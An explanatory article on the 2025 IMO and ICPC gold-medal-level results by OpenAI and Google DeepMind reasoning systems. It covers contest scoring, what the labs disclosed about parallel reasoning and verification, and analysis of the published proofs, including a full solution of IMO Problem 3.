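# Heavy-compute reasoning systems at the 2025 mathematics and programming olympiads

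## The two contests, how they are scored, and what was reported in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the world championship in mathematics for high-school students. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the oldest and largest programming competition for university students, and its season ends with the World Finals. In July 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, each reported that one of its systems had scored 35 out of 42 points on that year's IMO problems. In September, Google reported that its system had solved 10 of the 12 ICPC World Finals problems, and OpenAI reported that its system had solved all 12. The systems were language models that used far more computation on each problem than an ordinary chatbot uses on a question.

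People describe all four results as "gold-medal level", meaning that the same score would have earned a human entrant gold, though no AI system received a medal. The significance of this label depends on how the two contests award points and medals, which they do very differently.

### The mathematical olympiad

The IMO began in 1959. Each country sends up to six contestants, who work alone and must be under 20 and not yet at university. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), they sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators or computers. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). According to the IMO's explanation for newcomers, the organisers intend the problems to get harder in the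 order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so Problems 3 and 6 should be the hardest.

Markers score each problem from 0 to 7 in whole points, based on the contestant's proof. Some problems ask for a number or a formula, but a correct answer without a proof earns at most 1 point, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Markers give partial credit sparingly, so a total of 35 usually means five complete solutions and no points on the sixth problem.

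Marking is called coordination, and the host country provides the coordinators who do it. Before seeing any student's work, they try the problems and draft a mark scheme, which sets what each kind of partial progress is worth. The Jury, which consists of the national team leaders and a chair, approves the scheme. After the exam, each leader and deputy leader read their own team's scripts while the coordinators read the same scripts separately. Two coordinators then meet the leader and deputy to agree on a score. If they can't, the dispute goes to the captain for that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the whole Jury.

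Evan Chen, a coordinator in 2024 and 2025, described the job in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, which he published as vEnhance (2025). Coordinators joke that it is an "organized fight", with leaders as defence attorneys and coordinators as prosecutors, though Chen found it much friendlier than that. He marked Problem 3 in 2025, and the scheme was so harsh that the problem captain had to come over several times to assure a leader that the rules really were that strict. Marking schemes are meant to stay internal. An outside mathematician can recognise a complete proof without one, but has much less to go on when guessing how many points coordinators would deduct for a gap.

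The Jury awards medals last, and may give them to no more than half the contestants unless two-thirds of its members vote to exceed that limit. Gold, silver and bronze should be in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve gets gold. There is no fixed score for gold and no tie-break, so everyone with the same score gets the same medal. Joseph Myers (2026) writes in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* that since 2015 the Jury has debated the boundaries using medal counts and bar charts that omit the scores, to make it harder for leaders to vote in their own team's interest.

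### What the human contestants did in 2025

In July 2025, 630 contestants from 110 countries took the IMO on Australia's Sunshine Coast. The cut-offs were 35 points for gold, 28 for silver and 19 for bronze. The official table, the IMO's *Results*, lists 72 golds, 104 silvers and 145 bronzes. Its gold count should be used instead of the 67 in early news reports, which include Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) and a Reuters story on GDN Online.

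The 72 gold medals went to 11.4% of contestants, the largest share since 1981, because many contestants tied at 35 points. In the IMO's *Team Score Distribution*, a contestant with 35 points is ranked 27th, so 26 people scored higher and the other 46 gold medallists all had exactly 35. (Chen's post has a 45-way tie, but the official ranks imply 46.) With 321 medals in all, the 1:2:3 ratio of gold to silver to bronze would have given 53 or 54 golds. Because of the tie, the Jury could award either 26 or 72, and 72 was closer.

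The pile-up of scores came from Problem 6, which most strong contestants couldn't solve, although they could do the other five. NDTV reported that five contestants had perfect scores of 42, and according to the software developer Simon Willison, only six of the 630 got full marks on Problem 6. One person therefore solved Problem 6 completely but lost points elsewhere. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) lists marks of 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 0 for all three of the team's gold medallists. Both AI systems received the same marks.

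Chen, who was a marker, found Problems 1 to 5 "surprisingly accessible" and Problem 6 "brutal", and thought Problem 3 was too easy for its position. Chen normally feels lucky to solve a Problem 3 or a Problem 6 within four and a half hours, but had a written solution to this one about an hour after getting up at 5 a.m., and immediately concluded that the medal cut-offs would be high.

A score of 35 points was exactly the gold cutoff in 2025. If a marker had taken one point off any of the five proofs, the same performance would have been silver-medal level. A year earlier the cutoff was 29, and five complete solutions would have cleared it by six points. Epoch AI had warned before the contest that medals are a "fickle metric" for AI because the cutoff depends only on how the human contestants score, and problems that are hard for people are not always hard for machines. It is more useful to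 know which problems the systems solved in July than which medal their scores matched.

### The programming contest

At the ICPC World Finals, each university enters a team of three students who share one computer. In the 2025 finals, held in Baku on 4 September, 139 teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. For each problem, the team writes a program that must produce correct output within a time limit on test data the team has not seen. Under the ICPC's published rules for the finals, judges accept or reject each submission, with no partial credit. If they reject a program, they tell the team the type of error (it did not compile, crashed, ran too long or gave a wrong answer), and the team may fix it and submit again.

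Teams rank by the number of problems they solve, and the lower total time breaks ties. The time for each solved problem is the number of minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted submission, plus 20 minutes for each earlier rejected attempt at that problem, excluding compilation errors. Unsolved problems add no time. The winner, St. Petersburg State University, got Problem G accepted on its third attempt in minute 298, two minutes before the end, which added 298 + 40 = 338 minutes to its total. Its total for the 11 problems it solved was 1,478 minutes.

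The top four teams at the ICPC get gold. On the final scoreboard of the ICPC (2025), they had solved 11, 10, 10 and 9 problems. Fourteen teams solved nine, and only the fastest of them, Tsinghua University, won gold. Peking University, the next fastest, had a total time 22 minutes longer and won silver. Google's ten problems would have placed it above every team with nine, regardless of time, so its result was gold-medal level without a tie-break. OpenAI solved 12, one more than the best human team.

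The two contests have opposite weaknesses as tests of AI systems. Experts must grade IMO proofs, and the score can depend on a confidential mark scheme, but the contestant submits only one answer and gets no feedback. An ICPC program either passes its tests or fails, so there is little room to dispute the result. However, a rejected team learns something and can resubmit, which may help a system that can write and test many programs in a few minutes more than it helps three students sharing a computer.

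### Some vocabulary

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question by producing text one small piece at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, its attempts are scored, and training makes the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. In mathematics, as Epoch AI pointed out, developers had relied heavily on problems with short answers, which a computer can compare with an answer key. Proofs have no answer key, and language models had been correspondingly weaker at them.

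Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. One way to use more of it is long reasoning, in which the model writes one extended chain of intermediate steps before its final answer. Another is parallel thinking, in which the system explores several lines of reasoning at once and then chooses among them or combines them. A system can do both, since each parallel line can itself be long.

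Best-of-n is the crudest form of the parallel approach. The system generates n separate answers and submits the one chosen by a selection step. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* compared it to several students who work separately, then meet and hand in only the best solution. The comparison is fair, but the meeting helps little if the students can't tell a good proof from a bad one. Best-of-n therefore depends heavily on the verifier, a model (or a prompt to a model) that looks for errors in a proposed solution or scores it. The scaffold is the program around the model that controls when to generate, check, revise and submit.

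A natural-language proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose, and a person or a model has to read it to judge it. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. A formal proof that passes this check is correct, provided that the formal statement matches the original problem.

### The starting point in 2024

Google DeepMind's first medal-level result at the IMO relied on formal proof. In July 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) announced that two specialised systems had together solved four of that year's six problems, scoring 28 points, which was silver-medal level and one point short of gold. AlphaProof, which worked in Lean, solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. They solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. According to Scientific American, AlphaProof trained on about a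 million problems that a Gemini model (one of Google's language models) had translated into Lean, then generated candidate solutions and tried to prove or disprove them by searching over possible steps.

The systems worked under very different conditions from the students. People translated the problems into formal language by hand before the systems could start. The systems took minutes to produce one solution and up to three days for others, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

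One of the three problems AlphaProof solved was the hardest on the exam, which only five contestants solved. Epoch AI found this less impressive than the small number of solvers suggests, because AlphaProof applied the given condition repeatedly, in what amounted to a long case-by-case argument. A human solver would have built up general facts about the function.

General-purpose language models were further behind. Shortly before the 2025 IMO, according to Epoch AI, the best public models could solve two of the six problems on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has the same format and similar difficulty. Epoch AI forecast a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three IMO problems, but only a 5% chance that one would solve Problem 3 or Problem 6, or produce a really creative solution. Both companies' models then solved Problem 3. The forecast was clearly too low,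 but its author expected a Problem 3 of the usual difficulty, and Chen's morning working on the actual problem suggests that it was easier than usual, which would explain some of the surprise.

### The results announced in 2025

OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced the company's IMO score on X on 19 July. In the post, which Willison quoted, he wrote that an experimental model had produced natural-language proofs under the students' time limits, without tools or internet access. On 21 July, Google's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported the same score for a strengthened version of Deep Think, Gemini's heavy-compute reasoning mode. It had also worked in natural language from the official problem statements and within the time limit, so it needed neither the hand translation nor the days of computing required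 a year earlier.

Lin and Cheng (2025) announced Google's ICPC result on 17 September in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*. OpenAI's result had appeared on X by 18 September, when Liz Ticong (2025) reported it in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest*. GPT-5, which was already publicly available, had supplied 11 of OpenAI's 12 answers.

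| System | Contest | Score | Announced | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, experimental reasoning model | IMO 2025 | 35 of 42 | 19 July 2025 | Three former IMO medallists, in OpenAI's own evaluation |
| Google, advanced version of Gemini Deep Think | IMO 2025 | 35 of 42 | 21 July 2025 | IMO coordinators |
| Google, advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | ICPC World Finals 2025 | 10 of 12 | 17 September 2025 | Automatic tests; the ICPC confirmed the solutions |
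| OpenAI, GPT-5 and other reasoning models | ICPC World Finals 2025 | 12 of 12 | By 18 September 2025 | Automatic tests |

The IMO and the ICPC both confirmed Google's answers, but neither reviewed the system that produced them. Evidence about how the systems worked and how capable they were has to come from the developers' own accounts, the proofs they published, the testimony of officials, the ICPC record, tests of public models on the same problems, later systems whose builders disclosed their methods, and what AI has done since.

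## What the laboratories said about how their IMO systems worked

Neither Google nor OpenAI published a technical description of its system alongside its IMO score. Google released a blog post, OpenAI's researchers posted on X, and people from both teams gave interviews. Within days, Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, listed what was missing: how the systems worked, how the companies had trained them, how much each problem cost to solve, and why the systems did so much better than earlier models. Google has since answered small parts of these questions in two papers.

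### Google's account

Google's entry was a version of Gemini Deep Think with extra training. According to Luong and Lockhart, it used parallel thinking to explore several possible solutions at once and combine them before giving a final answer. Google trained it with new reinforcement learning techniques that could use more data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. The team also gave it access to a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions.

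The claim that it combined solutions is important because a best-of-n system discards every attempt but one, whereas a system that shares results between lines of reasoning might use a lemma from one to complete a proof begun in another. Jack Rae of Google, quoted in TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025), likewise described parallel chains of thought that could integrate with each other. Neither Rae nor Luong and Lockhart explained how this worked. A separate model might read all the lines and write a merged proof, or the lines might exchange results as they go.

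Luong said that Google trained its system on long, written-out solutions because training on final answers leaves the reasoning incomplete (Whitwam, 2025, *Gemini Deep Think learns math, wins gold medal at International Math Olympiad*).

It is less clear how the system used the corpus. Google could have trained the model on it, put examples from it in the prompt, or let the model look things up in it during the exam. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, a fact sheet for the public version, has almost the same sentence about the corpus in its section on training data. This suggests that Google used the corpus for training and did not reserve it for the IMO entry.

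In what seems to be an earlier wording of their acknowledgements, Luong and Lockhart credit two researchers with leading "an enhanced inference approach" and separately credit three with leading "Deep Think inference". (Inference here means running a trained model.) Google may therefore have put an extra scaffold around ordinary Deep Think, but nobody has explained what the enhanced approach was, and the current version merges these names into one list. The earlier wording also thanks 40 experts for providing data and evaluations.

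Google tested many candidate systems before the contest. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems that Google used to measure progress. They report how 170 internal systems from the IMO effort performed on the 30 harder problems.

Yi Tay, who co-led the training, described some of the work in a January 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think, On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore*. The team dropped AlphaProof, the Lean-based system of 2024, and used a single Gemini model from start to finish. They trained the final checkpoint (a saved version of the model) in about a week, and professors in Australia typed in the problems as they came out. Tay also discussed repeated sampling, majority voting and language models as judges, but the episode notes present these as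 general ways to improve reasoning, so the discussion is only weak evidence that the IMO system used them.

### OpenAI's account

In the announcement reproduced in the forum thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Wei gave two reasons why the result mattered. One was the length of the reasoning. Wei ranked four benchmarks by how long a problem takes a top human: about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 1 minute for MATH (harder school-competition problems), 10 minutes for AIME (an American contest with short answers) and 100 minutes for the IMO. The last figure is rounded, since students have an average of 90 minutes per problem.

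These are human times, not the model's running times. The two are easy to confuse because OpenAI was also making its models run longer. In a post quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), Noam Brown, one of Wei's two teammates, said that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, thought for seconds, its Deep Research tool for minutes, and the IMO model for hours.

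Wei's other reason was the training. He said OpenAI had gone beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards because proofs have no answer key. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a podcast interview with the whole team, he said improvement on hard-to-verify tasks was the early evidence that excited the team. The third member, Sheryl Hsu, told Scientific American, in *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), that "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers" contributed a lot to the success. OpenAI must therefore have had some way of scoring proofs, but nobody has described it. If a model did the scoring, the same model could also have verified proofs during the exam.

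Wei told Sequoia Capital that the ideas behind OpenAI's effort started coming together about six months before the interview, and that the final push took a couple of months. Brown said Wei did most of the work. Wei pointed out that the small group built on the work of OpenAI's pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference teams, which the popular summary of three people in two months leaves out. Colleagues were sceptical, and about two months before the contest one of them put the chance of gold below one in three.

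Towards the end the team increased test-time compute, and Hsu said the gains on an internal test set were surprising. Brown told Reuters, in *Google, OpenAI bag gold to mark breakthrough in mathematics capabilities* (2025), that OpenAI let the model think for longer and ran many lines of reasoning in parallel. He called this "very expensive" and declined to give a figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* mentioned hints that this was a multi-agent system, in which several copies of a model work on one problem. Brown confirmed to Sequoia that there was "a multi-agent component", but declined to describe the techniques.

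OpenAI started running the model at around 1 a.m., after the students had finished and the problems were public. Hsu kept the systems stable while Wei read the partial progress and checked proofs by hand. Brown couldn't follow the mathematics but could tell from the wording how a proof was going, because the text contained "good" a lot when it was working and question marks when it wasn't.

On Problem 6, the team often saw the phrase "seems hard". Hsu said they "threw a lot of compute" at the problem, and the final output was "No answer". Wei considered this kind of admission an early sign of progress. It would be useful to a mathematician who otherwise has to search a convincing proof for an error. Giving no answer could not have helped the score, because the IMO doesn't deduct points for a wrong attempt. This is also a single case. Brown claimed only that the model acknowledges not knowing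 "at least more frequently", and no one has published how often it gave up on problems it could have solved.

### Many attempts, one submission

Both companies ran lines of reasoning in parallel, and the value of this depends on how the system uses the results. The simplest case is best-of-n with independent attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.2 and n = 32, this is 1 − 0.8^32, or about 0.999.

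So the system almost certainly has at least one correct proof. But on average it has about 6 correct proofs and 26 wrong ones, and it can submit only one. If it picks at random, its chance of success is still 0.2, the same as with a single attempt.

Suppose instead that a verifier accepts 90% of correct proofs and 30% of wrong ones, and the system submits one of the accepted proofs. The chance that this proof is correct is

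(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43.

If the verifier accepts only 5% of wrong proofs, the chance rises to 0.82. Once there are enough attempts, only a better verifier improves the chance noticeably, because more attempts add correct and wrong proofs in the same proportion.

Real attempts are not independent, so repeated attempts help less than they would if they were. For example, a model with an average success rate of 0.2 might always solve one problem in five and never solve the other four, in which case 32 attempts are no better than one.

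Verifying proofs was still difficult for the models of 2025. Luong and colleagues gave several models a problem and a proposed proof, without a reference solution or marking guidelines, and asked them to grade the proof as correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. Google's IMO model chose the right grade 50.2% of the time. The four grades were roughly equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. This test is harder in some ways than choosing between a system's own attempts, because the system can compare those attempts and check each one repeatedly. Confusing "correct" with "almost correct" is also a small error, although at the 2025 IMO losing one point would have meant silver instead of gold.

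Majority voting doesn't solve the problem either. In the lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) gives the example of Minerva, an earlier language model whose score on MATH rose from 33.6% to 50.3% when it submitted its most common answer, and notes that this method stops improving before 100 samples. It also needs short answers that can match, and two correct proofs of the same theorem rarely share their wording.

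Problem 6 is a harder test of the verifier. If all 32 attempts are wrong and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong proofs, it will accept at least one with probability 1 − 0.95^32 = 0.81. OpenAI's system ran many lines of reasoning and still returned no answer. Either its selection step was strict or most of the lines ended in a report of failure, but OpenAI hasn't said which.

Unlike separate attempts, long reasoning lets later steps build on earlier ones and repair them. Suppose a proof needs four steps and the model gets each one right half the time. One attempt at the whole proof succeeds with probability 0.5^4, or 0.06. With four separate attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.23, and the correct one must still be identified. If the model instead detects each failed step and retries it, with up to four tries per step, it succeeds with probability (1 − 0.5^4)^4 = 0.77. Both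 approaches use at most 16 tries at a step in total.

The advantage depends on noticing the failed step, so long reasoning needs verification too. An early mistake that goes unnoticed can ruin everything after it. Long reasoning is also slow, since each step has to wait for the one before. Brown says parallel methods give an answer sooner but use computation less efficiently. With a limit of four and a half hours, a developer who wants to use more computation eventually has to run some of it in parallel.

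A gold medal also requires success on several problems. The 2025 cutoff was 35 points, equal to full marks on five of the six problems, so a system that scored nothing on the sixth could not lose a point on the other five. A system that solves each of five problems independently with probability 0.8 solves all five with probability 0.8^5 = 0.33. At 0.95 per problem this rises to 0.77, and a 90% chance of solving all five requires about 0.98 per problem.

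The same arithmetic limits what we can infer from one exam. We would expect a system with a reliability of 0.95 to get five out of five, but a system with a reliability of 0.8 would also do so about one time in three.

Google's own benchmark suggests that 35 points was above its model's average. The 30 harder problems in IMO-ProofBench make up five exams, and Luong and colleagues report that the IMO model earned 65.7% of the points, or about 28 out of 42 per exam. It scored the equivalent of 32 on altered versions of the 2024 IMO problems, 29 on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and an average of about 26 on three exams of new problems. The 2025 IMO suited it better, with five fairly accessible problems and one extremely hard one. Google may also have used less computation for the benchmark than for the contest, as the paper gives no figure for either.

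### A general system and a specialised one?

Reuters described both OpenAI's and Google's systems as general-purpose, and the details support that description. Some early descriptions made OpenAI's system sound general and Google's specialised. Whitwam called Google's a "specially tuned math AI", while Wei said that OpenAI had not relied on "narrow, task-specific methodology".

The Decoder quoted OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek as saying that the company's IMO model had received "very little IMO-specific work" and used no special evaluation framework. He said the same reinforcement learning system had also produced ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and a model that came second in a programming contest. His colleague Aidan McLaughlin said that OpenAI hadn't given the model any IMO-specific context.

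OpenAI's team spent the last two months before the IMO preparing for it, and Wei's group at the company is called MathGen. Brown wrote on X that the preceding months' work had involved collecting, curating and training on high-quality mathematical data. Google disclosed something similar about its own training.

The most obviously exam-specific parts of Google's system were a curated corpus and exam hints. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* reports that the Google researcher Vinay Ramasesh said a Deep Think system without either could reach the same score. The article doesn't include the proofs from that run or identify who marked them.

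Google's and OpenAI's systems look more alike than the announcements suggested. Both companies trained a large language model by reinforcement learning on a lot of mathematics, then ran it for hours, following many lines of reasoning at once. Google said it had written hints for the exam and OpenAI said it had not, but this is a small difference.

OpenAI's claim is also mainly about its methods. A training method can work in many fields even if a particular model trained with it is good mostly at mathematics. Commenters in the *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* thread asked what "not task-specific" meant and doubted that proofs are so hard to verify. Wei gave some support to the second doubt when he told Scientific American that mathematics is a good proving ground because it is fairly objective, and that people agree about proofs more easily than about poetry. Success with proofs is therefore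 only limited evidence that the method would work where judges disagree.

Marcus and his co-author, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, thought the odd, clipped style of OpenAI's proofs suggested that the system was "not simply a standard LLM" and might not be as broadly useful as ordinary language models. Wei explained the style more simply, saying that a small team in a hurry hadn't optimised for readability. The style is consistent with both explanations.

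### What the companies left out

Some of the missing facts have come out since July 2025, but only in part.

| Missing fact | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per problem | Relative figures in a later paper, no absolute amount | Hours of running time, "very expensive" |
| Number of parallel attempts | No figure | "Numerous" lines, no figure |
| Full prompts | General hints, text unpublished | No IMO-specific context, text unpublished |
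| How the system chose its answer | It combined several solutions, method unexplained | Multi-agent, details withheld |
| Failed or repeated contest runs | No account | No account |
| Output on Problem 6 | No account | "No answer" |

In the later Google paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) confirm that parallel thinking let Google adjust how much computation Deep Think used. They also report that a model from January 2026 needed about a hundredth of the computation to match earlier performance on the harder IMO-ProofBench problems. Without a starting figure, we can't use this ratio to work out how much computation the 2025 result took.

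The paper is more informative about verification. Feng and colleagues found that a model could recognise flaws it had missed while writing a proof if they separated the finished proof from the reasoning that led to it. They suggest that training may reward bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning makes a mistaken conclusion look well supported. But they were building Aletheia, a later research agent, and they don't say whether the "enhanced inference approach" of 2025 worked the same way.

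The accounts also don't show which ingredient mattered most. Finding out would require testing the system with one part removed at a time, and Ramasesh's remark about the hints and corpus is the nearest thing to such a test. Neither company has said what its system would have scored without the new reinforcement learning or the parallel lines of reasoning. Luong and Lockhart promised a version of Google's model to trusted testers, including mathematicians, but testers can see only how well a system performs, not what each part of its training contributed. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* covers the version that Google released to the public, not the contest version.

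The time limit of four and a half hours does not restrict how much computation a system uses, because a company can run any number of machines during that time. A hundred parallel lines of reasoning running throughout would use 450 hours of model time. Students also have to divide their session between three problems, whereas a system could work on all three at once for the full period. Neither company has said whether its system worked this way.

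Of all the missing facts, the number of failed runs could change the interpretation most. A system that solves each problem with probability 0.8 has a 0.33 probability of solving all five. If its developer ran the whole exam three times and reported the best result, the probability of reporting all five solved would be about 0.70. Nobody at either company has suggested that this happened. The OpenAI team's account of staying up to watch the results come in sounds like a single run, but it comes only from OpenAI employees.

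## What the published proofs show, problem by problem

Both companies published their systems' proofs for Problems 1 to 5. OpenAI put its proofs in a public repository, and Google DeepMind released its proofs in a 13-page document, *Gemini Deep Think for International Mathematical Olympiad 2025* (2025). Anyone who can follow the mathematics can check these proofs without relying on either company's account of its methods.

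### The six problems

Evan Chen, the marker quoted earlier, rates olympiad problems on his own difficulty scale, MOHS, where 5 is easy and 50 is extremely hard. The ratings and fields below come from Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025).

| Problem | Field | MOHS | Task | Score, both systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Find how many of the lines covering a triangle of points can be "sunny" | 7 |
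| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Prove that a certain line touches a certain circle | 7 |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Find how large a "bonza" function can get | 7 |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Find the possible first terms of a sequence built from divisors | 7 |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Decide who wins a two-player number game | 7 |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Find the fewest tiles that leave one square empty in every row and column | 0 |

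### Problem 3 in full

Problem 3, the hardest that either system solved, has a short solution. A function f from the positive integers to the positive integers is called bonza if f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for all positive integers a and b. The task is to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every bonza function f and every positive integer n.

Chen's *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (2025) proves in five steps that the answer is 4. Two bonza functions are easy to find: f(n) = n, and f(n) = 1 for every n. Neither ever exceeds n, so if these were the only ones, the answer would be 1.

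1. *f(n) divides n^n.* Set a and b both equal to n. Then f(n) divides n^n − f(n)^f(n). It also divides the second term, so it must divide the first. Every prime factor of f(n) is therefore a factor of n, and if p is prime, f(p) is either 1 or a power of p.

2. *Either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p.* Suppose f(p) is greater than 1 for some prime p. Setting a = p shows that p divides b^p − f(b)^f(p). By Fermat's little theorem, x^p and x leave the same remainder when divided by p. Since f(p) is a power of p, it follows that p divides b − f(b), whatever b is. If this happens for infinitely many primes, b − f(b) has infinitely many prime factors, so it must be 0 and f(b) = b. Otherwise f(q) = 1 for every large prime q. Given an odd prime p, choose such a q that does not leave remainder 1 when divided by p. Then f(p) divides q^p − 1, which is not a multiple of p, so f(p)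 = 1.

3. *Apart from the function f(n) = n, every value of f is a power of 2.* Suppose an odd prime r divides f(n). By step 1, r also divides n. Setting a = n and b = r shows that f(n) divides r^n − 1, because f(r) = 1. But then r divides r^n − 1, which is impossible.

4. *f(n) ≤ 4n.* If n is odd, f(n) is a power of 2 that divides an odd number, so it is 1. If n is even, write n = 2^k × m with m odd, and set b = 5. Then f(n) divides 5^n − 1, and the largest power of 2 that divides 5^n − 1 is 2^(k+2). So f(n) is at most 4 × 2^k, which is at most 4n. For n = 4, for example, 5^4 − 1 = 624 = 16 × 39, so f(4) is at most 16.

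5. *Some bonza function reaches 4n.* Let f(n) = 1 for odd n, f(4) = 16, and f(n) = 2 for every other even n. The condition holds automatically when a is odd. When a is even but not 4, it only requires b^a and f(b)^2 to be both odd or both even, and they are. When a = 4, it requires 16 to divide b^4 − f(b)^16, which is true because the fourth power of an odd number always leaves remainder 1 when divided by 16, and both terms are multiples of 16 when b is even. Since f(4) = 4 × 4, no constant below 4 will do.

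Google DeepMind's proof follows the same route and ends with the same example, differing mainly in step 2. Chen uses Dirichlet's theorem, a substantial result about how primes are distributed, to get a prime q with a suitable remainder. Google DeepMind's proof doesn't need the theorem. It lets M be the product of the primes with f(p) > 1 and shows that every other prime leaves remainder 1 when divided by M. If M is greater than 2, then M − 1 has a prime factor. This prime does not divide M, so it should leave remainder 1, but it is smaller than M, so its remainder is the prime itself. This contradiction means M is 1 or 2, so no odd prime has f(p) > 1. In step 4, Google DeepMind looks for the best odd value of b and chooses 3, while Chen just picks 5. Both values give the same bound.

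According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's proof uses the same approach with minor variations. Epoch AI printed OpenAI's version of step 3, where the argument is identical to the one above.

This agreement is not very striking, because vEnhance, a marker for this problem, found that basically all correct solutions passed through the same milestones. The condition holds for every a and b, so substituting values gives a lot of information, and primes are natural values to try. The difficulty is in being careful. Some students proved f(p) = 1 only for large primes, and others miscounted the powers of 2 and got too small a constant. One construction failed only because it set f(2) = 8, which satisfies the bound in step 4 but not step 1, since 8 does not divide 2^2. The systems' proofs are good evidence that they could carry out a natural plan without such slips, but the problem didn't require an unusual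 one.

### Problem 1: sunny lines

The problem people found easiest gave machines more trouble. It concerns a triangle of points (a, b), where a and b are positive integers with a + b ≤ n + 1 and n is at least 3. Exactly n different lines must cover all the points. A line is sunny if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle. The task is to find how many of the n lines can be sunny, and the answer is 0, 1 or 3.

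Chen counts the 3(n − 1) points on the edge of the triangle. A line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them. If no line ran along a side, n lines would cover at most 2n edge points, which is fewer than 3(n − 1) once n is 4 or more. So some line must run along a side, and that line is not sunny. Removing it and the points it covers leaves a triangle one size smaller, one line fewer and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this reduces the problem to n = 3, which has only six points and a few cases to check.

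Epoch AI called Google's and OpenAI's proofs logically similar and noted that both use paragraphs of algebra for a reduction that Chen does in a sentence. It guessed that language models lack the spatial intuition to see that removing a side leaves a similar triangle. Some forum readers saw a clearer difference between the two proofs. They found OpenAI's approach more human, since it also reduces the triangle to size 3, and Google's less intuitive but neater in handling the awkward case of two sunny lines.

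Google's proof removes all the non-sunny lines at once. A lemma shows that if there are five vertical lines, for example, they must cover the five leftmost columns. If one of those columns were missed, the non-vertical lines would have to cover it, but each can cover only one of its points and there are too few of them. The same holds for the other two non-sunny directions. Removing all these lines leaves a smaller triangle of size k, which exactly k sunny lines must cover.

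The proof then uses Chen's edge count on this smaller triangle. The triangle has 3k − 3 edge points and the k sunny lines cover at most 2k of them, so k is at most 3. For k = 2 there are only three points, and the line through any two of them runs along a side, so two sunny lines can't cover all three. A proof that stops at n = 3 has to rule out two sunny lines by trying the possible positions of the third line. The central count is the same, as Epoch AI said, but Google's reduction is different and arguably better organised. The paragraphs of algebra come partly from a more general lemma and partly from a lack of spatial intuition.

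According to the *Seed Prover Announcement*, ByteDance's Seed Prover, which writes formal proofs in Lean, got full marks on Problems 2 to 5 during the contest but only 2 points out of 7 on Problem 1, which it completed afterwards. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) compared the length of another system's proofs with human solutions. The system's proof of Problem 1 was more than three times as long as the human one (1,105 words and symbols against 321), while its proofs of Problems 2 and 5 were about the same length as the human solutions.

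### Problems 2, 4 and 5

The two companies' proofs differ most on Problem 2, which involves two intersecting circles and asks for a proof that a certain line is tangent to a third circle. Marcus and Davis reported that OpenAI's system translated the whole problem into algebra and wrote more than 300 lines of manipulation, while Google's gave the kind of Euclidean argument that the problem's author probably had in mind. The technical report *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) makes the same contrast more cautiously, calling OpenAI's approach analytic and Google's more geometric.

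Google's proof is better described as "more geometric", since its central idea is geometric but it also uses a fair amount of calculation. It introduces a fourth point that forms a parallelogram with the two centres and one of the points where the circles meet, and shows that the line touches the third circle at that point. Chen's solution uses the same point but reaches it by comparing angles, while Google's proof calculates lengths with vectors and the law of cosines, then uses coordinates to check which side of a line two points are on.

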